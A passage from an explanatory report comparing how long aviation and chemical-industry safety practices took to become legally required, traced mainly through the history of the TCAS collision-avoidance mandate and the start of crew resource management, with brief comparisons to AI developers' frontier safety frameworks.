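# How fast safety practices became standard in aviation and the chemical industry, compared with AI

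## What does it mean for a safety practice to become standard, and how is the speed measured?

Four safety practices in aviation and the chemical industry took between about seven years and several decades to go from invention to legal requirement. Some safeguards for the most capable AI models made a similar transition between 2023 and 2026.

A practice becomes standard when the industry or the law expects it of every comparable firm. This can happen without legislation, because engineers take the practice to new jobs, customers ask about it and firms copy each other. When the law requires a practice, the requirement is called a mandate, which is legally binding, unlike guidance or a voluntary promise. Speed is measured by the adoption lag, the time between two stated milestones in the process of becoming standard.

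The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is cockpit equipment that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. Crew resource management (CRM) is training that teaches flight crews to communicate, share decisions and challenge errors. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a plant's design with a set list of guide words, looking for dangerous ways the plant could deviate from it. Process safety management (PSM) is a system of linked duties for preventing large releases of dangerous chemicals. The 1992 US rule that requires it is usually called by the same name. A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer of frontier AI states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it will then apply. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

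### Who can make a rule binding

Four public bodies recur in the older cases, but only two of them can impose binding rules on firms. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US aviation. According to its *What we do*, it issues and enforces regulations and minimum standards for making, operating and maintaining aircraft. The FAA also publishes advisory circulars, which describe acceptable ways to meet a rule but are not binding. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which Congress created under a 1970 act, sets and enforces standards for workplaces, including chemical plants.

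The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot make rules for airlines. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, has 90 days to answer each recommendation in writing. The Secretary can adopt all of it, adopt part of it or refuse, and must give publicly available reasons for anything short of full adoption. Describing its own record in testimony, the FAA said that it acts on "the vast majority" of the board's recommendations. "Acts on" is imprecise, since the FAA also conceded in that testimony that it sometimes cannot do exactly what the board asked.

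The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which the 1944 Chicago Convention established, writes standards for its 193 member states. ICAO calls putting them into effect "a sovereign regulatory responsibility of state authorities", so a standard becomes law for an airline only once the airline's own government has adopted it. A government may diverge from a standard, but Article 38 of the convention requires it to notify ICAO of the difference immediately, according to ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)*. Albisinni (2022) argues that, for rules that are not formally binding, the standards are highly effective.

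ICAO says a standard usually takes about two years to go from first proposal to adoption. This figure isn't comparable to the lags for TCAS or CRM, because it covers only drafting and approval. The two years start well after someone noticed the hazard and end before any airline has had to change anything.

A legislature can also set the timetable a regulator must follow. In 1987 Congress ordered the FAA to require TCAS and set the deadline. Some airlines and other commenters wanted up to seven years to comply. The FAA replied in the resulting rule, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989), that the statute did not allow it to extend the deadline for aircraft with more than 30 passenger seats.

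### Seven milestones

Seven points are worth dating separately, from when a danger arises to when guarding against it becomes a duty. The right-hand column uses an invented example, a vapour alarm for fuel depots.

| Milestone | What has happened by then | Vapour alarm (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard recognised | Investigators, regulators or firms have described the danger publicly | 1960 |
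| First working version | Somebody has built the equipment, or run the course or procedure, and it works in a trial | 1970 |
| First use by a leading firm | A major firm relies on it in ordinary operations | 1975 |
| Shared guidance | A regulator or industry body has published advice on how to do it | 1980 |
| Common practice | Most comparable firms do it, whatever the law says | 1984 |
| Legal duty | A legislature or regulator has issued a binding rule | 1986 |
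| Compliance date | Firms must have it in place | 1990 |

The vapour alarm took 30 years to become standard if we count from the recognition of the hazard to the compliance date, but 15 if we count from the first use by a leading firm. Both figures are correct, though a campaigner for faster regulation would quote the first and a trade association the second. If we end the count at the legal duty instead of the compliance date, the time from first use falls to 11 years.

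A lag counted from the hazard measures how long people lived with a known danger, including the years when nobody knew how to fix it. Counting from the first working version leaves those years out and measures only how long an existing remedy took to become standard. Mixing the two starting points makes comparisons misleading. If the count for aviation begins with a famous midair collision and the count for AI begins with the first company framework, AI will look faster even if its safeguards spread at the same pace.

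The date a practice became standard also depends on which firms are counted. The early TCAS rules were based on passenger seats, so they left out aircraft that carried only cargo. The FAA's *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2003) switched to weight and performance to include cargo aircraft above 33,000 pounds. Similarly, FAA (2011) extended CRM training to all operators under part 135, the rules for commuter and charter flying, turning existing guidance into law. Counting each practice as standard only after these later rules adds roughly a decade or more to both lags.

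The milestones also do not always arrive in order. The 1989 rule also required a simpler device, TCAS I, on certain aircraft with 10 to 30 seats, before any manufacturer had built one. The FAA considered the underlying technology ready and extended the deadline from five years to six to allow for the remaining work. In the chemical industry, some firms were probably analyzing hazards before the law required it. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* let employers count suitable hazard analyses finished after May 1987, five years before the rule took effect, an allowance that would make little sense otherwise.

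Common practice, meaning adoption by most of an industry, is the hardest milestone to pin down because, unlike a law, it has no official date. It can also be unclear whether firms are doing the same thing. Around the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 all published safety frameworks. Wildeford notes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that companies seem to avoid using the same name for them. Counting these documents as one practice is a reasonable judgement, but requiring matching tests and thresholds would put the date later.

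### Four kinds of duty

A mandate can require a firm to install equipment, train people, run a process or publish a document. These requirements differ considerably in cost, in how long they take to meet, and in what an inspector can check afterwards.

For safety equipment such as TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, compliance is easy to check because an aircraft either has the unit or doesn't, but getting the unit into aircraft is slow. When the FAA wrote its TCAS rule, operators needed a separate approval for each manufacturer's design on each type and model of aircraft, and the agency had told Congress that finishing certification within 18 months would be extremely difficult. Some of the delay for this kind of equipment comes from engineering and paperwork, and political will can't remove all of it.

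The FAA's *Air Carrier and Commercial Operator Training Programs* (1995) required airlines to train staff in crew resource management. This kind of requirement applies to each employee. Under the current rule, the FAA's *Crew and dispatcher resource management training* (2024), an airline may not use anyone as a pilot, flight attendant or dispatcher until that person has completed approved training. Firms can phase in the training by job, and the FAA's *Compliance dates* (1996) gave flight attendants and dispatchers a year longer than flight crew. Training records show who attended the course, but they are much weaker evidence that a first officer will speak up when a captain is making a mistake.

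PSM requires employers to analyse the hazards of each covered operation and update the analysis at least every five years. The team doing the analysis must include somebody who knows the operation and somebody who knows the method, and the employer must resolve the team's findings and document what it did about them. OSHA phased in the first analyses, with a quarter due by May 1994 and the rest by May 1997. PSM is largely a performance-based rule, meaning that it sets the required result or process and leaves the means to the firm. Employers may choose among six named methods of analysis, including HAZOP, or use an appropriate equivalent. A plant can therefore comply with the US rule without ever doing a HAZOP, which complicates any claim that the law made HAZOP standard.

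A duty to publish a document is the lightest of the four, at least at first, because a developer can write a safety framework in weeks without certifying hardware or training a workforce. PSM also requires many documents, including written operating procedures that the employer must certify every year, but OSHA requires action as well. The employer must schedule the work that findings call for and complete it as soon as possible. The important questions about an AI law are whether the developer must do what its document promises and whether anyone outside the company can check. A short lag for a publication duty is weak evidence that AI firms move faster than airlines did, because the airlines had more to do.

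### The limits of four cases

All four older practices became standard. The sample leaves out ideas that engineers proposed and industry ignored, or that a regulator considered and dropped. This makes the average lag too short, because it excludes any practice that is still not standard after fifty years. It also makes causes hard to identify. Even if a disaster preceded each success, a study would also need to count the disasters that led to no new rule. A fuller study could begin with the FAA's database of NTSB recommendations, which goes back to 1963 and includes the agency's replies, so researchers could count the refusals.

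This problem is worse for AI. Developers began publishing frontier safety frameworks in 2023. If the lag is counted from that year, it can be at most about three years for any safeguard that had become a legal duty by late 2026. Slower cases may well exist, but they are still in progress, so nobody can measure their lag yet.

Four cases are also too few to separate the possible causes statistically, which include accidents, regulators, insurers, the kind of duty and the industry. The cases are not independent either, because the FAA wrote both aviation rules and the PSM rule mentions HAZOP. A comparison this small can still trace the order of events within each case and test sweeping claims. For example, a single mandate that arrived without a disaster would disprove the claim that only disasters produce mandates.

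### Who has drawn lessons for AI before

Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020) examined whether competition would push firms to neglect safety as they adopted AI, using aviation as the test case. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, reports that Hunt interviewed practitioners and found little sign of such a race to the bottom. Firms were introducing automation first in predictive maintenance, route planning and decision support, and holding it back from flight control. One reason is that a crash frightens passengers away from every airline, so the industry discourages competition over safety. When an Airbus advertisement hinted that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it. The finding is reassuring, but strict regulators had already shaped the industry for decades, so it is weak evidence of how firms behave before such regulation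 exists.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied the earlier stage in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They drew four lessons for AI companies from voluntary, industry-led safety schemes in aviation and four from those in nuclear power. Five of their recommendations are for industry consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum, which AI developers set up, and two are for national regulators.

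Others have borrowed particular safety mechanisms for AI. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) points to anonymous, nonpunitive reporting, which lets analysts look for accident precursors. RAND researchers studied seven US security compliance regimes, including the chemical industry's, for ways to protect frontier AI. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares risk management in nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation.

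Researchers disagree about whether lessons from other industries can be applied to AI in this way. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and concluded that many uses of the analogy do not require the two fields to be alike. For example, it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. That seems right for ideas about policy, but a ten-year lag in one industry helps predict the lag in another only if similar things cause the delay.

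*AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, objects to using slow-changing industries as models for AI, because new AI models arrive every few months and can make earlier risk assessments obsolete. It draws techniques from finance and cybersecurity instead. By the same reasoning, a long wait between a legal duty and its compliance date could leave AI firms installing a safeguard that no longer fits their models. Aviation had a mild form of this problem. When Congress required TCAS II on airliners in 1987, a successor was already in development, and the statute required that the new equipment be upgradeable to the successor's standard.

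## Why did collision-avoidance equipment take from 1956 to 1993 to become compulsory on US airliners?

Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon on June 30, 1956, and the airline industry began looking for a device that would warn pilots of nearby aircraft. US airlines had until December 30, 1993 to fit one to every airliner with more than 30 passenger seats. Finding a design that could work in crowded airspace without requiring every private pilot to buy new equipment took about 25 of those 37 years. Testing, legislation and installation took the rest. The accident that prompted the law happened in August 1986, a little over seven years before the final deadline.

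### How TCAS works

TCAS uses the transponder, a small radio that most aircraft already carried so that ground radar could identify them. The transponder answers a radar signal with a coded reply, which in newer models includes the aircraft's altitude. A TCAS unit sends out its own signal about once a second and listens for replies. It works out each aircraft's distance from the delay before the reply, its altitude from the code, and its bearing with a direction-finding antenna (Harman, 1989, *TCAS*).

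The unit then estimates how long the two aircraft have before they are closest to each other. Engineers call this time tau, and Florida International University's *Traffic Alert/Collision Avoidance System* credits the idea to John Morrell, during work on an early system at Bendix Radio:

tau = range ÷ closing speed

Two airliners 8 nautical miles apart and flying straight at each other at 480 knots each have a closing speed of 960 knots, or 16 nautical miles a minute, and would meet in 30 seconds. If one were instead behind the other and flying 60 knots faster, it would take eight minutes to catch up. An alarm based on distance alone would either come too late in the head-on case or go off constantly in ordinary traffic. Tau, the distance divided by the closing speed, accounts for this difference, and the unit can calculate it from successive range measurements without an accurate bearing.

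*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes two kinds of alert. The first, a traffic advisory, prompts the pilot to look for the other aircraft. Between 20 and 48 seconds before a predicted collision, depending on altitude, a recorded voice says "traffic, traffic" and the intruder's symbol changes on a cockpit display. If the danger persists, a resolution advisory follows 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision, with a command such as "climb, climb".

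The software projects both a climb and a descent, and picks whichever leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft. It assumes that the pilot takes five seconds to react and then settles into a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute. It then looks for the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough room. In the 30-second example, a pilot who followed the standard climb would be nearly 600 feet higher by the time the aircraft met. TCAS never advises a turn, because its bearing measurements are generally too rough to show whether left or right is safer.

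If both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate over a data link so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. If both units select a climb at the same moment, the unit on the aircraft with the lower identification number continues to advise a climb and the other switches to a descent.

How well TCAS works depends on what the other aircraft carries. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder. If the transponder doesn't report altitude, TCAS can warn of traffic but can't recommend a manoeuvre. An airline that fits TCAS to its whole fleet is therefore still unprotected against a light aircraft whose owner hasn't bought a transponder.

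### Devices that could detect only each other

The Grand Canyon collision killed 128 people, according to FAA (2012), and another over New York in 1960 killed 134. In 1956 the Civil Aeronautics Administration, the FAA's predecessor, reported on four years of tests and concluded that only general use of proximity warning devices would substantially reduce the growing threat of collisions.

At first, nobody could build practical collision-avoidance equipment. Florida International University describes a device from the 1950s that tried to predict how narrowly two aircraft would miss each other. It never found a market, because it needed accurate bearings, had trouble in turbulence and was too bulky. Bendix avoided the bearing problem by using time instead of distance. Another system, EROS, needed a very expensive atomic clock in every aircraft, synchronized with a master clock. Each aircraft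 broadcast at an allotted time, so a receiver could calculate its distance from the signal's delay.

A worse problem than cost was that each of these systems protected an aircraft only against others carrying the same device, so the first airline to buy one would have gained almost nothing. Private owners had even less reason to buy, since a basic unit would have made their aircraft visible to airliners without showing the owners any traffic. According to an FAA paper in *Time and Frequency Relating to Collision Avoidance System* (1971), the most promising system still required both aircraft to carry it, although the agency wanted one that could detect any aircraft.

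There was also less pressure than the death tolls might suggest. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions, found in *TCAS Development and the Federal Role* (1989) that air traffic control had improved so much that no two airliners under positive control had collided since 1965. The FAA supported the industry's work on airborne devices but did not directly develop or evaluate them until 1971.

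In 1971 two House subcommittees heard testimony that collision-avoidance systems should be mandatory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Collision-Avoidance Gear* (1986). The FAA answered that the commercial equipment was not ready, and the proposal went no further. But the agency agreed to keep testing three rival systems, from Honeywell, McDonnell Douglas (the maker of EROS) and RCA, and did so until 1975. It concluded that the systems gave good protection in some airspace but had severe limitations in dense traffic, and that they would work only if every aircraft carried one.

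On December 16, 1975, the researcher David Israel told senior FAA officials that none of the three systems had worked as delivered. After refinements, he said, Honeywell's was the clear choice and could be highly effective by 1983–84, but he recommended giving priority to a different design that used existing transponders. The FAA estimated that Honeywell's system would have to go into 190,000 aircraft at a total cost of $600 million, and that the transponder design would cost half as much.

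This decision may have delayed the equipment by a decade. James Pope, an FAA official who fought it and lost his job, later alleged that 770 people had died in collisions that the rejected equipment would have prevented. According to the FAA's 1989 rule, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated his allegations twice and found them baseless. Pope's description of the equipment as "ready-to-go" is hard to reconcile with Israel's account of the trials. Israel's date of 1983–84 was probably optimistic too, since somebody would have had to make tens of thousands of private owners buy a device that mainly protected airliners.

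Those owners preferred the transponder design. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance and Separation Assurance* (1980), the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association and several airline groups agreed in late 1976 to support it, although the rival approach carried the least technical risk.

### Making old transponders do a new job

Engineers first demonstrated the transponder-based design, the Beacon Collision Avoidance System (BCAS), in 1974. It was very attractive because the first aircraft to carry it would immediately be protected against every other aircraft with a transponder. The FAA assigned the surveillance part to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the collision logic to the MITRE Corporation, but the design then took years to make reliable.

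The difficulty arose because the developers were not allowed to modify existing transponders. The signal formats dated from just after the Second World War and were designed for radar on the ground. When signals travelled between two aircraft, they also bounced off the land or sea below, and the echoes overlapped the original. Harman, who worked on the project at Lincoln Laboratory, writes that some knowledgeable people thought the echoes would make the concept impractical.

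The laboratory tested this by flying two instrumented aircraft at the same altitude on slowly diverging paths. One sent short pulses and the other recorded the pulses and their echoes. The crews flew at several heights over ocean, cities, forest, desert and frozen lakes, and found echoes everywhere. Over calm sea, with both antennas under the fuselage, the echo could be stronger than the direct signal. The engineers therefore relied mainly on an antenna on top of the aircraft. They also made the receiver briefly less sensitive after each strong pulse, so that it did not pick up most of the weaker echoes that followed.

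The other main problem was that one signal could trigger overlapping replies from every transponder nearby. The solution, known as "whisper-shout", was to send a weak signal first, which only close or sensitive transponders answered, and then a stronger one that those transponders ignored. TCAS also had to avoid interfering with the ground radars that used the same frequencies. The early airborne versions of BCAS had caused too much interference in busy airspace, and the known remedy needed expensive ground equipment.

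The FAA expanded the BCAS programme after an airliner and a light aircraft collided over San Diego in 1978, killing 144 people. In June 1981 the FAA's administrator, J. Lynn Helms, chose an improved version of BCAS that needed no ground equipment and named it TCAS. Helms said progress on TCAS would be gradual.

The first equipment standard came in 1983 from the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics (RTCA), a joint committee of government and industry that writes minimum performance standards for aircraft electronics. The FAA usually adopts these standards and approves any manufacturer's design that meets them. Most of the TCAS standard consisted of computer algorithms, so RTCA could keep revising it as tests exposed faults.

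Progress between 1982 and 1986 was slow, and the causes are harder to establish. Piedmont Airlines had carried an early version on scheduled flights from November 1981, with the displays hidden from the crew, but its pilots didn't fly with a working display until March 1987. Engineers spent part of that time adapting the system to dense traffic. The FAA had chosen in 1981 to leave adoption voluntary. In 1986, the Los Angeles Times reported several competing explanations for the delay. An airline trade official said the government was holding back aviation trust fund money to offset other spending. Representative Dan Glickman blamed a passive FAA and an industry unwilling to pay. FAA engineers blamed technical problems and admitted making some mistakes. Donald Engen, who then headed the agency, said everybody shared the blame.

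### Cerritos and the 1987 law

On August 31, 1986, an Aeromexico airliner and a private aircraft collided over Cerritos, near Los Angeles, and 82 people died. Less than three weeks later, Engen announced that the FAA would make airlines install TCAS. The agency could act that quickly because the basic design and a published standard already existed, whereas after the 1956 collision there was no equipment it could have required.

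The airlines did not oppose the mandate in principle, and their trade association said they had been planning to install the equipment anyway. Each unit would cost up to $100,000, while a new Boeing 747 cost about $125 million. Equipping about 3,000 airliners could cost more than $300 million.

The strongest objections to the system itself came from the Air Line Pilots Association, which called TCAS II, the version for airliners, dangerous. It argued that if one aircraft in a stack waiting to land climbed suddenly, it could set off a chain of conflicts with those above. It also pointed out that a fully loaded jet near its maximum altitude might climb at only 500 feet a minute, a third of what the software assumed. The union wanted the FAA to skip to TCAS III, a planned successor that would also advise turns. Waiting would have been a mistake, since more than 20 years later Kuchar and Drumm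 described a system that still advised only vertical maneuvers because its bearing measurements weren't accurate enough for turns.

By March 1987 the House was considering a bill called the *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Act*. In August the FAA published its own proposal, which would have given large airliners three years to comply. On December 30 the president signed Public Law 100-223, the Airport and Airway Safety and Capacity Expansion Act, which contained the TCAS requirement. Because the FAA had announced its intentions before the law passed, it is unclear how much of the change was due to the accident and how much to Congress.

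Histories of TCAS disagree about the law's original deadline. OTA and Harman give the end of 1991, while Kuchar and Drumm give the end of 1992 and say that a later law added one year. The text of the statute supports 1991. It gave the FAA 18 months from enactment, until June 30, 1989, to complete certification, and required installation within 30 months after that, by December 30, 1991. Although the 30 months began at certification, the FAA treated the two periods as a single 48-month limit, so late certification would not have moved the deadline. The later law allowed an extension of up to two years, so Kuchar and Drumm's two errors cancel out, and the histories agree on a final deadline at the end of 1993.

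TCAS could direct a pilot to climb or descend only if the other aircraft had a transponder that reported its altitude. Harman cites a 1983 estimate that the other aircraft would have a transponder in 92% of an airliner's close encounters, but one that reported altitude in only 61%. In the 1987 law, Congress therefore also ordered the FAA to require altitude-reporting transponders more widely. The FAA did so in June 1988 for flights near busy airports and above 10,000 feet, about two and a half years before the first airliners had to carry TCAS.

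### What the trial flights changed

Airlines tested TCAS on passenger flights while the FAA was writing the rule. In Piedmont's 1987–88 trial, pilots could act on the display only in clear weather. They liked how it helped them spot traffic, but the system produced more alerts than expected. United Airlines then flew two aircraft with near-production units from January to July 1988. In 2,066 flight hours, they logged 933 traffic advisories and 68 resolution advisories (instructions to manoeuvre), or about one resolution advisory every 30 hours. United judged that the system substantially improved safety and wanted to use it routinely if software changes removed disruptive and unnecessary alerts.

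The most serious known fault arose when the other aircraft changed course after TCAS had given its advice. The software could not solve the new conflict, so it marked its advice invalid and left the crew to resolve the conflict themselves. A revision called Change 6 let it calculate another manoeuvre, and also made it less likely to advise a manoeuvre that would take one aircraft through the other's altitude. Engineers had identified the fault before the United flights. Those flights led to plans for Change 7, which was to reduce the number of traffic alerts at low altitude.

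NASA tested airline crews in simulators, and its *Collision Avoidance System* reports that they responded correctly within the five seconds that the software allows. The crews preferred a vertical speed dial that marked the safe range in green to one that marked only the forbidden range in red, and the green marking became part of TCAS.

### Why the deadline moved to 1993

The FAA issued its final rule in January 1989 with the 1991 deadline. Most foreign respondents had objected that the United States was acting alone, before ICAO had agreed on international specifications. US airlines mainly objected to the schedule. At an OTA workshop, Ulf Gustafsson, an engineer at United, said he wanted a good system "tomorrow" but could not "vote yes for the '91 deadline".

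*Implementing TCAS*, the second part of OTA's 1989 report, estimated that installing the equipment would take 500 to 1,000 hours of labour per aircraft and keep each one on the ground for about five days. The industry would need about 1,000 more technicians, who were already hard to find, and airlines had to install windshear warning systems in the same period with the same staff. Large jets had a maintenance stop long enough for the work only about once every four years. Airlines had roughly two years, so they would have to take about half the fleet out of service outside its normal maintenance schedule.

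Airlines also had a financial reason to delay installation, since they could pay later and avoid buying units that would soon need modification. OTA expected that the share of the fleet with TCAS could jump from under 10% to over 80% in twelve months. If the software had a fault that appeared only in heavy traffic, the industry might not discover it until most of the fleet had TCAS.

OTA's closest precedent was the ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots who are about to fly into terrain. In December 1974 the FAA gave airlines one year to install it. Early units gave so many false alarms that pilots lost confidence in them, the FAA extended the deadline by six months, and some airlines were still late at the end of 1976. Yet the rate of crashes into terrain fell sharply. The precedent supports both sides of the argument, since the rushed mandate caused these problems but also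 seems to have saved lives. TCAS was riskier to rush, however, because units in different aircraft have to work together and their advice can disrupt air traffic control.

Congress accepted the case for more time in *Public Law 101-236* (1989). The law, signed that December, let the FAA extend the deadline by up to two years and ordered a one-year evaluation of TCAS in service. The FAA's *Airborne Low-Altitude Windshear Equipment Requirements and TCAS II Implementation Schedule* (1990) extended the deadline by the full two years but added intermediate targets. US airlines with more than 30 covered aircraft had to equip 20% of them by December 30, 1990, 50% by December 30, 1991, and 100% by December 30, 1993.

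The new schedule was stricter in one respect. Its 20% target brought some installations forward, because most airlines had not planned to take delivery of the equipment until 1991. The FAA refused to exempt airlines with up to 50 aircraft from the early targets, partly because an exemption would have spared them costs that their competitors had to bear. It dropped those targets for foreign carriers, which do not reserve particular aircraft for US routes.

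Regional airlines later cited the extension when they asked for more time to install the simpler TCAS I (FAA, 1994).

Problems in the first years of service largely justified the caution. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Interim Reports Give TCAS Mixed Reviews* (1992) described false alarms during arrivals and departures at some airports, and "strong negative feelings" among air traffic controllers. The original software reacted to transponders on ships and bridges, and in one reported case to the pilot's own aircraft. It also issued commands for descending aircraft to climb to avoid others that were about to level off safely below them. Some pilots began to ignore the alerts. After MITRE revised the software, Delta Air Lines reported 80% fewer conflict alerts, according to Florida International University. The revised version came into use in 1993, while airlines were still installing the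 equipment on the rest of their fleets.

These are the dates for TCAS II on large US airliners, using the milestones defined earlier:

| Milestone | Event | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard recognised | Federal test report and Grand Canyon collision | 1956 |
| First working version | Demonstration of the transponder-based design | 1974 |
| Shared guidance | First RTCA equipment standard | 1983 |
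| Legal duty | Public Law 100-223, then the FAA's rule | December 1987 and January 1989 |
| First use by a leading firm | First commercial units in service | 1990 |
| Common practice | Target of half the covered fleet at large airlines | December 1991 |
| Compliance date | All covered airliners | December 30, 1993 |

The equipment became compulsory 37 years after the hazard was recognised, 19 years after the 1974 demonstration and 12 years after the first Piedmont flights in 1981. The 19-year figure overstates the delay in adopting a workable system, because the one demonstrated in 1974 could not yet cope with busy airspace. Congress acted before the equipment was in ordinary commercial use, when airlines had flown only a few trial units, so in this case the law did not simply make the rest of the industry copy its leading firms.

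### International adoption and the Überlingen collision

RTCA approved Version 7 of the standard in December 1997. According to the FAA's *TCAS Home Page*, other countries adopted it as the international standard, and most of Europe, Japan and Australia made the equipment compulsory. ICAO's worldwide requirement began in January 2003, nine years after the US deadline. It covered turbine-powered aircraft with more than 30 passenger seats or a maximum take-off weight above 15,000 kg. In January 2005 ICAO lowered the thresholds to 19 seats and 5,700 kg.

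By then a collision had shown that installing the same equipment everywhere was not enough. On July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had working TCAS. A Swiss air traffic controller, who had noticed the conflict late, told the Russian crew to descend. Moments later their TCAS issued an instruction to climb, but they followed the controller. The cargo aircraft's TCAS had correctly issued the opposite instruction, to descend, and its crew obeyed. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

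Two TCAS aircraft receive coordinated advisories, which work only if both crews follow them. Germany's accident investigators found that the international rules on this were incomplete and partly contradictory. Before the FAA issued its 1989 rule, a commenter had argued that TCAS would be effective only if pilots' responses were standard and mandatory. The FAA replied that a mandatory response was neither necessary nor appropriate, and left the subject to training guidance. It also refused to give pilots blanket immunity for obeying or ignoring an advisory, because a captain has final authority over the aircraft.

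That position was defensible when the software still produced many false alarms, because a crew forced to obey a bad instruction could be worse off. It became harder to defend as the alerts improved and more aircraft carried the equipment. After Überlingen, ICAO made clear that pilots should follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise. In 2007, Kuchar and Drumm reported that pilots were trained to follow it unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. According to an FAA booklet, the standard for the next software version, approved in June 2008, improved how TCAS reverses its advice when two aircraft are climbing or descending together. The equipment became compulsory on US airliners in 1993, but agreement on how pilots should respond to it took about another decade.

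### Washington, 2025

On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet was coming in to land, and TCAS does not give climb or descend commands close to the ground, where following them could cause a crash.

Much of the debate since then has been about a different technology, Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). ADS-B Out continually broadcasts an aircraft's position, while ADS-B In receives other aircraft's positions and can show them to the pilot. US rules already require ADS-B Out around busy airports, but not ADS-B In. The NTSB found in simulations that ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, according to *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026).

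The protection again depends partly on the other aircraft. The helicopter had its ADS-B Out switched off under a military exemption, and investigators found that the unit would not have worked anyway, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026).

The Senate unanimously passed the Rotorcraft Operations Transparency and Oversight Reform (ROTOR) Act in December 2025. The House passed a rival bill, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency (ALERT) Act, in April 2026. The House bill covered more of the NTSB's 50 recommendations than the Senate's, but the board had objected to its original version, partly because that version did not fully adopt the proposed ADS-B In mandate. Negotiators settled the civilian terms in November, then spent several more weeks on the military ones.

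On December 7, 2026, the committee leaders announced the final text of a compromise bill, called the ROTOR Act. Aircraft already required to have ADS-B Out would also need ADS-B In by December 31, 2031 (Walsh, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, 2026). The military could no longer use its exemption for routine or training flights, or for transporting other federal officials (Senate Commerce Committee, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*, 2026). The bill would also have the FAA plan for ACAS X, a newer collision-avoidance system meant to give more protection at low altitude. Neither chamber had voted on the compromise when it was announced, and leaders expected to attach it to a year-end package.

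If the bill becomes law, the deadline will fall six years and eleven months after the collision, compared with seven years and four months between Cerritos and the TCAS deadline. The intervals are similar even though ADS-B In needed far less development. Some airlines already had it in newer aircraft before the bill, and private pilots often use a portable receiver with an iPad.

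## How did crew resource management go from a 1979 workshop to a training requirement?

Crew resource management (CRM) got its original name, cockpit resource management, at a NASA workshop in 1979. United Airlines started the first comprehensive US programme in 1981. In December 1995 the FAA required airlines to provide the training, with a deadline of March 1998 for pilots. By then some large airlines had been teaching it voluntarily for more than a decade, and researchers still could not show that it prevented accidents.

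### A crew that knew the fuel was low

On December 28, 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 was approaching Portland, Oregon, with 189 people aboard. The landing gear dropped with a thump, and the cockpit lights did not confirm that all of it had locked. The gear was down, according to the NTSB's *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979). Corrosion had let part of the mechanism pull apart, and the gear's sudden fall had disabled a switch. The flight engineer checked the mechanical indicators on the wings, which showed that the main gear was locked. United's manual allowed the captain to land on that evidence, but he circled at 5,000 feet while the crew discussed the problem and the flight attendants prepared the passengers for a rough landing.

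At about 5:49 p.m. the first officer asked about the fuel, and the captain answered that 5,000 pounds remained. The engines were burning about 220 pounds a minute, so the tanks would be empty at about 6:12. The captain planned to land at about 6:05 with 4,000 pounds left, but at that rate only about 1,500 would remain by then. The flight engineer objected that another fifteen minutes would "really run us low on fuel here". The captain kept to the plan, and later sent the engineer to check on the cabin.

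When the engineer came back, he reported about 3,000 pounds of fuel. The aircraft was then five nautical miles from the airport and heading away from it. The captain replied with instructions for what to do if the gear collapsed on touchdown. Some minutes later the first officer said they were losing an engine, and the captain asked why. The aircraft crashed in a Portland suburb at about 6:15, killing ten people.

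The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the captain's failure to monitor the fuel and to respond to the crew's remarks about it. It added that the other two crew members either had not grasped how serious the situation was or had not got their concern across. Both had mentioned fuel, but neither told the captain how many minutes were left while there was still time to reach the runway. United's operations manual already instructed crew members to alert the captain immediately if they noticed a departure from safe practices, so another written instruction would probably have changed little.

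### What the training changes

The "resources" in the name include equipment as well as people, according to Driskell and Adams's *Crew Resource Management* (1992), a handbook for the FAA. Captains learn to share out the work and ask for others' views, while junior crew members learn to state a concern plainly and press it if nobody responds.

At Portland, a captain trained in this way might have told one pilot to watch the fuel and set a time to start the approach, whether or not the cabin was ready. The flight engineer might have said the tanks would be empty at 6:12 and asked to turn towards the runway immediately.

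Crews practise these skills in line-oriented flight training (LOFT), flying a complete trip in a realistic simulator. According to NASA's *Airline Crew Training*, instructors introduce emergencies that the crew can handle only by working together. They record the session on video, and the crew reviews it afterwards. Cliff Lawson, a training coordinator at United, thought this review was especially valuable because pilots could see how their own manner affected everyone else.

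### Research before the crash

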